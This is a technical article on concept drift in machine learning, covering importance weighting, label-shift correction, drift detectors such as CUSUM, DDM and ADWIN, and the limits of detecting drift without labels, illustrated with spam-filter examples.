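Hidden context can reduce accuracy considerably. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, used recordings from an optical sensor that measures insects' wing beats, which vary with temperature. One classifier, trained on recordings made at six temperatures from 24 to 34°C but not given the temperature, reached an accuracy of 84%. Separate classifiers for each temperature averaged 90%, even though each had less training data. At 24°C the single classifier reached 66% and the separate one 86%, while at 28°C they were equally accurate. The wing-beat frequencies of two mosquito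 species overlapped by 36% with all temperatures pooled, but by only 23% on average within one temperature.

However, recording more variables does not always remove real concept drift. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020) point out in *Analysis of Drifting Features* that either adding or removing an input can make it disappear. For example, suppose that half of the messages with links also have attachments. At first, 90% of the messages with both are spam, compared with 30% of those with only a link, and later the two figures swap. Given only that a message has a link, the chance that it is spam is 60% throughout. Given both inputs, P(Y|X) has changed for every message with a link.

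Adding the exact time as an input also makes real concept drift disappear, because P(Y|X) at a given moment has only one value and so cannot change. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, proves that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time. But adding the exact time does not improve predictions, since the training data contain no examples from future moments. A recorded context helps only if its values recur. The month is no help in a spam filter's first December, and it will cause errors if December spam changes from one year to the next.

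Researchers disagree about whether regular seasons are drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept because people know they are coming. Žliobaitė also excludes periodic seasons but includes those with uncertain timing, such as the summer peak in ice cream sales, which can start at a different time each year. Webb and colleagues count both kinds as drift, which is correct if concept drift means any change in the joint distribution. Predictability still matters in practice because engineers can add a known season to the inputs but have to detect an unknown one. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) proposes that a detector with access to a variable such as the season should ignore changes that the variable explains and react to the rest.

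### Discard, fade or store

How best to use old data depends on the pattern of change. After a sudden drift, most of the old data describe a relation that no longer holds, so the usual advice is to discard them. Webb and colleagues add that the old model may still be worth refining if the change was small. The change may also affect only some inputs. If a new form of fraud appears while the others continue unchanged, only the part of the model that covers the new form needs replacing.

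In incremental drift, examples resemble current data less as they age, which suits fading, a method that gives older examples less weight. Gradual drift is harder to handle, because old examples remain useful while the old concept still produces some of the data. Žliobaitė reports that designers generally prefer windows of recent data for sudden drift, and selecting examples by criteria other than age alone for gradual and recurring drift. The start of a gradual drift is also easy to miss, because the first few examples of the new concept look like noise.

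After a blip, the best model is the one from before it. A shop that retrains its sales model on Cyber Monday and cannot restore the old version will make worse predictions on Tuesday. But during a blip, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether a lasting change has begun, so keeping the old model for some time after replacing it is an easy precaution.

Recurring drift is the main reason to store old data or models for longer. In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined when this is worthwhile. They used a model that predicts the label of a new table row from labelled rows supplied with it, so changing those rows adapts the model without retraining. When an old concept returned in three artificial streams, keeping only the latest rows in memory gave 17% to 51% accuracy over the next five batches. Emptying the memory at each detected change gave 81% to 88%,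 and restoring the old rows from the returning concept gave at least 99%. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing the wrong rows.

The value of storage depends on how fast the model could learn the concept again. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average gain in accuracy while a concept is back is as follows, apart from a small term for the first batch:

gain = (1/J) × Σ max(0, a_stored − a(jB)), summed over j = 1, …, J − 1

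Suppose a recurring concept stays for J batches of B rows each. Accuracy is a_stored with the stored rows and a(jB) after relearning from jB new rows. The gain from using the stored rows is the average of a_stored − a(jB) over the J batches. For example, if the concept stays for 10 batches of 100 rows, the stored rows give 95% accuracy, and relearning gives 65%, 75%, 85% and then 95% after one to four batches, the gain is (30 + 20 + 10)/10, or 6 percentage points. If the concept stays for 100 batches, the gain falls to 0.6 points. If one batch is enough to relearn the concept, the formula gives no gain. Wu and colleagues found that their model learned some concepts from 50 rows but needed more than 1,000 for others.

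The proof assumes that each stored set contains rows from only one concept. Wu and colleagues tested eight artificial streams, storing the data in segments of 500 rows. Reusing stored segments was 3.1 percentage points more accurate than emptying the memory at each detected change when the segment boundaries matched the changes, but 3.7 points less accurate when the changes fell 200 rows into a segment. Their full method therefore tries to locate the changes before storing any data. On 29 real streams, where nobody had marked the concepts, it was more accurate than using a window of recent rows on 24.

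Engineers often have to choose among these policies without knowing which pattern they face. *Learning from Data Streams* notes that very little research shows what kinds of drift occur in practice. It is also unclear which pattern is hardest to handle. Souza and colleagues concluded from their insect data that algorithms adapt less easily to incremental changes. In the streams with balanced classes, their most accurate method scored only 64% under purely incremental drift, compared with 74% to 78% under the other patterns. In the unbalanced versions, however, it scored 79% under incremental drift and 78% to 80% under the others.

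## Correcting for covariate and prior shift without new labels

New inputs usually arrive well before their labels. If the change is purely covariate shift or purely prior shift, old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs are enough to correct a model.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old examples still show the right relation between inputs and labels, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting counts each old example more or less than once, according to how much more or less common its input has become:

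w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The expected loss under the new distribution is a sum over inputs and labels. Multiplying and dividing by P_old(x) turns it into an average over the old distribution:

E_new[ L(Y, f(X)) ] = Σ P_new(x) × P(y|x) × L(y, f(x))

= Σ P_old(x) × w(x) × P(y|x) × L(y, f(x))

= E_old[ w(X) × L(Y, f(X)) ]

In case (a) of the mailbox example, the share of messages with links rose from 40% to 70%. The weights are 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, for messages with links and 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, for the rest. The rule "flag links" is wrong on 40% of messages with links and 10% of the rest, so its weighted error on the old mail is 0.4 × 1.75 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 31%. This equals its error on the new mail and can be calculated without new labels.

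The same weights can be used in training, mainly when the model is misspecified. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this ratio is the best weight for a misspecified model when there is enough data. Suppose a straight line is fitted to Y = X², as in the earlier example, but the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the new ones from 1 to 2. The unweighted line, Y = 2X − 2/3, predicts 3.33 at X = 2, where the right answer is 4. Giving old inputs above 1 a weight of 2 and those below 1 a weight of 0 produces the line Y = 3X − 13/6, which predicts 3.83.

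The method requires two conditions. First, every new input must have had some chance of occurring in the old data. If the old inputs ranged only from 0 to 1, there would be no examples above 1 to reweight. Second, P(Y|X) must be the same in both periods, because the derivation uses a single P(y|x). Engineers can partly check the first condition by comparing old and new inputs, but they cannot check the second without new labels.

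### Effective sample size and smaller weights

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it depends more on fewer examples. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In case (a), the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.4 × 1.75² + 0.6 × 0.5² = 1.375. The effective sample size is therefore 1/1.375, or about 73%, of the original, so 10,000 old messages have an effective sample size of about 7,300.

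Larger shifts reduce the effective sample size far more. If only 1% of the old messages had contained links, each of those would have a weight of 70, and 10,000 old messages would have an effective sample size of about 200. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) describes how a few observations then dominate the fit and its variance rises sharply.

One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 and 1, which lowers the variance but adds bias. Setting λ = 0 makes all weights equal, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. With λ = 0.5, the weights in case (a) become 1.32 and 0.71, and the effective sample size rises to 91%. But after the weights are rescaled to average 1, the estimated error is 27% instead of 31%.

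The best λ depends on the size of the shift, the noise and how wrong the model is, and engineers rarely know these. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a linear model at several values of λ and average the results, with weights chosen from the data. In their simulations, this often predicted better than choosing a single λ.

Another remedy is to put a mixture of the old and new distributions in the denominator:

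w_mix(x) = P_new(x) / [α × P_old(x) + (1 − α) × P_new(x)]

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which applies importance weighting to reward models, mentions both remedies. With α at 0.5, no weight can exceed 2. In the example with 1% of links, the weight of 70 falls to 1.97 and the effective sample size rises from 2% to 91%. This lowers the variance but removes nearly all of the correction, because the weighted data then resemble mail in which 4% of messages contain links, when the true share is 70%.

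### Density-ratio estimation

Estimating P_old(x) and P_new(x) separately and then taking their ratio works poorly, because densities are hard to estimate when there are many features, and a real message has thousands. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, proposed estimating the ratio directly. Their method chooses weights that bring the weighted old distribution as close as possible to the new one in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the weights averaging 1 over the old inputs.

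Another common method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose an engineer pools 1,000 old and 1,000 new messages from case (a). Links appear in 400 of the old messages and 700 of the new, so a message with a link has a 700/1,100, or 64%, chance of being new. The odds that it is new are 700 to 400, or 1.75, which is the weight for messages with links. If the two samples differ in size, the engineer multiplies the odds by the number of old messages divided by the number of new ones.

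If this classifier is almost always right, the old and new inputs barely overlap, and most weights will be either huge or close to zero. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions telescoping for distributions that are far apart. This technique estimates the ratio in steps through intermediate distributions. It can improve the estimate of the weights, but it can't make up for a lack of old examples in regions where the new inputs fall.

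Weighting for shifts in irrelevant features also reduces the effective sample size. Suppose the share of messages that pass through a certain mail server rises from 10% to 90%, and the server has nothing to do with links or spam. Weights that account for both changes are still correct, but the effective sample size in case (a) falls from 73% to 9%. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting.

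Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, use a neural network to compress each input into a shorter representation that keeps what predicts the label. They then estimate the weights from these representations. On six artificial and real datasets, this method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. However, if the network discards something relevant, the relation between representation and label can differ between old and new data even though P(Y|X) has not changed, as with the hidden contexts of the previous section.

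### Weighting with flexible models

Weighting should therefore matter less for models flexible enough to fit the true relation, and experiments mostly support this. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded if the network could completely separate the classes in its training data. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) traced this to the usual loss functions, which fall exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. Losses that fall more slowly restored the effect of the weights.

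*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 methods of adapting a model without new labels, seven of which reweight the old data. On artificial data with covariate shift, a flexible classifier reached 88% accuracy without adaptation, 85% to 89% with reweighting, and 92% when trained on labelled new data. With a linear classifier, reweighting improved accuracy significantly.

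On each of eight real datasets, the method of Sugiyama and colleagues scored within about one percentage point of the unadapted model. Lalou and colleagues suggest that the old and new inputs often overlapped too little, so tuning favoured nearly equal weights. They conclude that reweighting seldom does much harm, but in their own results, a version that fits one bell curve to the old inputs and another to the new ones lowered accuracy from 91% to 46% on phishing data and from 54% to 11% on handwritten digits. The safety of reweighting therefore depends on how well the density ratio is estimated.

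### Inverting the confusion matrix

Under prior shift, the weight depends on the label: w(y) = P_new(y)/P_old(y). The new labels are missing, but we can estimate how common each label has become from the model's predictions on new inputs. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe the following method as already standard.

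In case (b), the rule "flag links" flags 80% of spam and 22.9% of wanted mail. These rates stay the same under prior shift because the make-up of each class does. If s is the new share of spam, the rule should flag this share of all messages:

flag rate = 0.800 × s + 0.229 × (1 − s)

It now flags 57.1%, so:

s = (0.571 − 0.229) / (0.800 − 0.229) = 0.60

Spam has risen from 30% to 60% of the mail. The weights are 0.6/0.3, or 2, for spam and 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, for wanted mail. An engineer can retrain the model with these weights, or keep it as it is and multiply its odds of spam by the ratio of the weights, which is the same factor of 3.5 as before.

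With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class:

P_new(prediction i) = Σ P_old(prediction i | class j) × P_new(class j), summed over all classes j

The conditional probabilities on the right form the confusion matrix, and inverting it solves the equations. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimated shares approach the true ones as the data grow if the change is prior shift, every class in the new data also occurred in the old data, and the matrix is invertible. The model can be inaccurate or report wrong probabilities, provided its error rates within each class are known. Lipton and colleagues estimate those rates from labelled old examples that the model did not train on, since a model usually does better on its own training data.

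The method fails when the model barely distinguishes the classes. In the mailbox example, the denominator is 0.571, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes 1.75 points in the estimated share of spam. If a filter flagged 30% of spam and 25% of wanted mail, the denominator would be 0.05 and the same error would become 20 points. The equations can also give a negative share. Lipton and colleagues replace negative weights with zero, and don't correct the model if the matrix is too close to non-invertible.

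Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative based on expectation-maximization, a general procedure for fitting models with missing data. It starts with the old share of spam, uses that share to adjust the model's spam probability for each new message, and takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the next estimate of the share. It repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing much. In case (b), the estimates are 30%, 39%, 45%, 50% and 53%, and continue towards 60%. Unlike matrix inversion, this method requires the model's original probabilities to be reasonably accurate.

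They tested both methods on three medical datasets, with equal classes in training and a 20/80 split in testing:

| Dataset | No correction | Confusion matrix | Expectation-maximization | True shares known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 74.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.1% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Both corrections recovered most of the accuracy that knowing the true shares would have given. In a separate test on artificial data where the shares had not changed, correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.8% or 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore advise testing for a change in the shares before correcting.

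*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts these two approaches as the state of the art for correcting a model after training. For deep networks, *RLSbench* (2023) found that popular adaptation methods often helped when the class shares stayed the same, but did worse than no adaptation when the shares changed severely. Balancing the classes during training and reweighting the final classifier by the estimated new shares made these methods significantly better than no adaptation.

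Researchers now apply similar corrections to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) adjusts CLIP's predictions as new images arrive, without retraining the model. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the highest average accuracy among the methods it compares on ten datasets. Its method also shifts the image features, so the gain does not come from prior correction alone.

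### What happens under real concept drift

Suppose that spammers start putting links in 40% of their messages instead of 80%, and nothing else changes. Spam is still 30% of the mail, but links now appear in 28% of messages instead of 40%. This is real concept drift. An engineer who sees only the new messages might apply either correction:

| | Truth | Importance weighting | Confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
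| Spam overall | 30% | 24% | 9% |
| Spam among messages with a link | 43% | 60% | 26% |
| Spam among messages without a link | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Error of the rule "flag links" | 34% | 18% | 23% |

The filter's error has risen from 22% to 34%, but importance weighting gives an estimate of 18%. The estimate from the confusion matrix wrongly implies that most of the spam has disappeared. With 10,000 new messages, its 95% confidence interval for the share of spam would run from about 7.5% to 10.5% if the old error rates were known exactly. More messages would narrow this interval but would not correct the estimate.

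The drift in case (c) is even harder to notice, because the shares of links and of spam stayed the same. Every importance weight is 1 and the confusion-matrix estimate is still 30%, so both corrections leave the filter unchanged, with an estimated error of 22% when the true error is 58%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a partial check for prior shift. If the old examples still do not resemble the new inputs after being weighted by the estimated class weights, something other than the class shares has changed. The check needs more than one yes-or-no input, because some share of spam can nearly always match a single flag rate. Importance weighting has no equivalent check, because its weights are chosen to make the old inputs resemble the new ones whether or not P(Y|X) has changed.

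The same problem arises when a language model judges whether another model's answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the two-class formula applied to spam above to correct the share of answers judged correct. If researchers measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's, they assume that the rates are the same for both.

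Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the results with shared error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other, and neither confidence interval included zero. The uncorrected results were less wrong, putting Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind.

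Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. A different estimator starts from each model's accuracy on human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to refine it. This estimator put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points. Even this partial success required labels for both models' answers.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues that in healthcare, several parts of the joint distribution usually change at once, and that methods designed for a single type of shift cannot correct these combined shifts.

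## How drift detectors work and what they miss

The corrections in the previous section go wrong when the relation between inputs and labels changes, so engineers need to detect such changes. A drift detector computes a statistic from the stream and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines the two ways a detector can fail. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the distribution has not changed, and the detection delay is the number of time steps between a change and its alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

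Some detectors watch the model's errors and therefore need labels. Others watch only the inputs.

### The Page-Hinkley test and DDM

One way to watch errors is to add up how far they exceed the normal number. Let e be 1 when the model gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and let p₀ be the normal error rate. The detector updates a sum after each example:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − δ), with an alarm when S_t exceeds λ

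The small allowance δ makes the sum tend to fall while the error rate is stable. If p₀ is 10% and δ is 0.01, each error adds 0.89 and each correct prediction subtracts 0.11. In a stable period, the sum loses 0.01 per example on average and keeps returning to zero. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the sum gains an average of 0.19 per example and climbs from zero to a threshold of 25 after about 130 examples.

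This is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The Page-Hinkley test is a version that usually replaces the fixed p₀ with the running average of the errors so far. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected delay as approximately λ/(Δe − δ), where Δe is the jump in the error rate. The delay therefore grows in proportion to λ, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. In the example, raising λ from 25 to 50 doubles the delay to about 260 examples but lengthens the average wait for a false alarm from very roughly 100,000 examples to more than 10 million. Any finite threshold will eventually give a false alarm, because a long enough run of errors will occur by chance.

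The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, sets its threshold from the model's own record. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, compute the error rate p over all i examples since the last reset, along with its standard deviation:

s = √[ p × (1 − p) / i ]

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then compares the current p + s with two lines:

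warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

Suppose a filter has made 90 errors on 900 messages, and p + s is now at its lowest. Then p_min is 0.10, s_min is √(0.09/900), or 0.01, and the drift line is 0.13. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the filter will have made about 120 errors after 100 more messages. The overall rate is then 120/1,000, or 0.12, and s is 0.0103, so p + s has just crossed the drift line. It crossed the warning line about 47 messages after the jump. DDM trains the new model on the messages since the warning, and here there are only about 50. If p + s falls back below the warning line before it reaches the drift line, DDM treats the warning as false and keeps the old model.

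A longer stable period makes DDM slower to detect drift. After 9,000 messages with 10% errors, s_min is 0.0032 and the alarm line is lower, at 0.1095. But each new error changes the overall rate far less, so the alarm comes only after about 290 messages. The delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the stable period.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets and on prices from an Australian electricity market. On one artificial dataset, where the labels were reversed halfway through, a neural network finished with an error of 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, improved little with DDM on any of the eight. DDM correctly raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time.

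### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids DDM's slowdown by comparing recent errors with older ones instead of averaging them all. It keeps a window of the n latest errors and considers the ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ errors and a newer part with n₁. It signals a change if, for any split, the two average error rates differ by more than this threshold:

ε_cut = √[ (1/(2m)) × ln(4n/δ) ], where m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)

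The confidence setting is δ, and a smaller δ means fewer false alarms. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to be from the true mean. The threshold is higher when either part is short, because a short part gives a less reliable average. The n inside the logarithm corrects for testing many splits.

With δ at 0.002, and assuming that the observed error rates equal the true ones, the three detectors react to a jump from 10% to 30% as follows:

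| Detector | Delay after 900 stable examples | Delay after 9,000 stable examples |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (fixed p₀, λ = 25, δ = 0.01) | 130 | 130 |
| DDM | 100 | 290 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | 230 | 215 |

A long history helps ADWIN slightly because it makes the average of the older data more precise. Comparing the delays does not show which detector is better, because the detectors' settings allow different numbers of false alarms.

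ADWIN also uses the test to choose the length of its window. As long as no split shows a significant difference, the window grows and its average becomes more precise. When a split shows a significant difference, ADWIN deletes the oldest errors until no split does. Some old data can remain because a small old part no longer differs significantly from the rest. In the example with 900 stable messages, about 435 of them would still be in the window after 300 new messages, and about 225 after 1,000. To save memory, ADWIN stores older errors as totals for blocks of increasing size.

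### Benchmarks of error-based detectors

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors, all at their default settings, on 16 streams with known change points. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but was also among the most prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but reacted slowly. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift.

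A detector's performance also depends heavily on the model it monitors. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues found that DDM averaged 238,456 examples between false alarms with naive Bayes, but 1,408 with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive. DDM scored best of three detectors with naive Bayes and worst with the tree on a measure that combines delay, false alarms and missed changes. A ranking of detectors obtained with one model may therefore not hold for another.

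In June 2026, Khan and Sadaoui published an evaluation of 15 methods that they class as "learner-based", meaning that the methods monitor a model's performance. However, one of them, D3, monitors inputs, and four are ensembles, which combine several models and replace or reweight them as data arrive. Khan and Sadaoui measured how well the classifier predicted, using the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). They did not report detection delays or false alarms, although they knew where the changes were in their artificial streams.

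The 11 methods that worked with a single Hoeffding tree averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 on artificial streams with sudden drift, and between 0.58 and 0.60 with gradual drift. Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of Hoeffding trees, averaged 0.94 on both. This is evidence for ensembles but only weak evidence about detectors, since every tree in that forest has its own ADWIN detector. The scores on the two real streams need checking because those for one group of detectors are nearly identical to those for another. Either the choice of detector barely mattered or there is a copying error.

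### Models that adapt before the alarm

An adaptive model can also remove the evidence that a detector needs. Engineers may run an adaptive forest to keep predictions accurate and a separate detector to alert staff to changes. In October 2026, Minato and colleagues showed that the forest can recover before the detector's sum reaches its threshold.

In one simulation, sudden changes raised the error rate of an Adaptive Random Forest by between 2 and 50 percentage points, and CUSUM monitored its errors. With the threshold λ at 25, CUSUM missed every change below 11 points, 8% of changes near 33 points, and 96% of changes of 50 points. The largest changes were hard to detect because the forest learned the new concept so quickly. A change of 50 points adds 0.49 per example to the sum, so the sum would need about 51 examples to reach 25, but the forest recovered before then. On average, the sum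 peaked at about 33 for changes of 19 to 25 points, but at only 19 for changes of 50 points.

Minato and colleagues then disabled parts of the forest to find the cause. Ordinary learning within the existing trees removed 98.6% of the excess error. Replacing the first outdated tree removed 0.7%, but could still determine whether the detector raised an alarm. With λ at 50 and a jump of 33 points, CUSUM detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace any trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it worked normally.

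On simulated financial data, Page-Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 changes when it monitored a single Hoeffding tree and none when it monitored the forest. EDDM, a relative of DDM that tracks the distance between successive errors, detected 882 with the single tree and none with the forest. ADWIN still detected nearly all of them with the forest because it compares averages and doesn't have to accumulate a large sum. Lowering λ to 8 restored detection in the first experiment but caused too many false alarms when the data was noisy. On a noisy stream from the INSECTS benchmark with one real change, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms when it monitored the forest and 7 when it monitored a single tree.

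A missed alarm matters less if the predictions have already recovered, but a bank's fraud team still needs to know that criminals have changed their methods. Minato and colleagues found that removing a forest's internal detectors made the changes visible again but lowered its accuracy after the largest change by about 24 percentage points. Their simulated boundary shifts were all sudden, so the size of the effect under gradual drift is still unknown.

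### Tests on the inputs

Detectors that track errors also miss changes that don't affect the error rate. In case (b) of the mailbox example, the share of spam doubled while the filter's error rate barely changed. For this reason, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* advises against loss-based detectors as a general tool for monitoring, where the aim is to notice any change in the data. A test on the inputs would easily detect the change in case (b), since the share of messages with links rose from 40% to 57%.

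The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one numerical feature, such as message length, in an old sample and a new one. F(x) is the share of a sample with values no greater than x, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of | F_old(x) − F_new(x) |

In the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, D is the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. For two samples of n examples each, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.92/√n. With 1,000 messages in each sample, the shares of messages at or below some length must differ by more than about 6 percentage points. The test handles one feature at a time, so it misses changes in how features combine. If links and attachments each stay as common as before but start to appear together, neither feature's distribution changes.

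A kernel two-sample test compares all features at once. A kernel k is a function that measures how similar two examples are. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares average similarity within and between the samples:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

Suppose k is 1 when two messages agree on whether they contain a link and 0 otherwise. If the share with links rises from 40% to 70%, k averages 0.52 over pairs of old messages, 0.58 over pairs of new messages and 0.46 over mixed pairs, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would be zero if the shares were equal. To see how large a value chance can produce, the engineer shuffles the old and new examples together many times and recomputes the statistic each time. With a suitable kernel, the statistic is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but with a poorly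 chosen one, it may take very many examples to detect a difference.

The third approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in density-ratio estimation. The Discriminative Drift Detector, or D3, trains its classifier on a window of older inputs followed by a smaller number of recent ones, and raises an alarm if the classifier's AUC reaches a threshold. For the same rise in links, the AUC would be 0.65, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.7. Khan and Sadaoui note that D3's results depend on the choice of classifier and that it detects only changes a linear boundary can separate.

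### Repeated tests and harmless changes

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one out of 20 tests when nothing has changed. An engineer who tests 20 independent features every day will get at least one false alarm on 64% of days. Dividing the level by 20, to 0.25% per feature, reduces this to about 5% of days, which is still around 18 days a year. ADWIN's logarithm corrects for the number of splits it tests at one moment, but not for repeating the tests as new examples arrive.

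Many other alarms are correct but useless. The threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test falls as the samples grow, so with 100,000 messages in each sample, a difference of 0.6 percentage points is significant. Such a difference may not affect the predictions, and even a much larger one may not if it is in a feature like the mail server a message passed through. Bayram and colleagues count this as a drawback of all detectors based on the data distribution. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that staff waste effort labeling new data to check an alarm, only to find the model unaffected.

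Acting on needless alarms can also lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues report that on a dataset of airline flights, an error-based detector called HDDM-W raised 36 alarms and the model's accuracy was 48.6%. They then adjusted the detector's threshold after each alarm by running three models side by side for a while: one that had adapted a step earlier, one that adapted at the alarm and one that did not adapt. If the model that did not adapt was the most accurate, they raised the threshold. This cut the alarms to three and increased accuracy to 58.3%. Nobody knows when the airline data changed, so some of the 33 missing alarms may have been correct.

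Lu and colleagues also prove that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This is true almost by definition, because a fixed threshold is a special case of a changing one, and it does not guarantee that their method finds the best changing threshold. Another of their theorems, which matters more in practice, shows that even a detector with no delay and no false alarms may not give the highest accuracy, because adapting to a very small change can make the model lose more knowledge than it gains. Researchers disagree about whether a detector is worth having at all, compared with regular retraining.

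### The limit on detection without labels

In case (c) of the mailbox example, P(Y|X) changed and the filter's error rose from 22% to 58%, but the share of messages with links stayed the same. Suppose that nothing else about the inputs changed either. No detector can find this change without new labels, for the following reasons:

1. Without new labels, a detector has only the old labelled data, the new inputs, and quantities computed from these, such as the model's predictions.
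2. Consider two worlds with the same old data and the same distribution of new inputs. In world A the relation P(Y|X) is unchanged, and in world B it has changed.
3. Every possible set of data that the detector could receive is then equally probable in both worlds.
4. The detector's alarm depends only on that data, and perhaps on random numbers of its own. The probability of an alarm is therefore the same in both worlds.

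A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm in world B 5% of the time, which is no better than raising alarms at random. More data or a better algorithm would not help, because the argument applies to every function of the data.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states a more general version for worlds whose inputs may differ a little:

| P_A(alarm) − P_B(alarm) | ≤ TV

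TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event the detector can observe. If it is small, even the best detector can do only slightly better than guessing, and at zero it can do no better. The distance applies to the whole sequence of inputs, so a detector could still pick up a change in their order or grouping even if each input alone had the same distribution as before.

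Sanderink illustrated this with image classification, pooling scores that predict the model's error on each image. The pooled scores separated corrupted images from normal ones with an AUC of 0.955, but the AUC was exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise found that a pure change in P(Y|X) affected none of its label-free measures. The argument holds without these results, which confirm that the software works as it should.

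As *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* notes, a detector without labels can find drift that involves P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) has changed too. But its alarm does not show whether P(Y|X) has changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the old joint distribution and the new P(X) perfectly is not enough to work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy. That also requires assumptions, such as covariate shift or prior shift, that leave only one possible P(Y|X).

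### Ways around the limit and what they assume

Detectors that monitor inputs are often useful because P(X) and P(Y|X) tend to change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) identifies this as the assumption behind unsupervised detection. Oda's results on INSECTS support it, since both distributions changed at all five documented change points. However, whether the assumption holds depends on the application, and it cannot be confirmed from unlabelled data.

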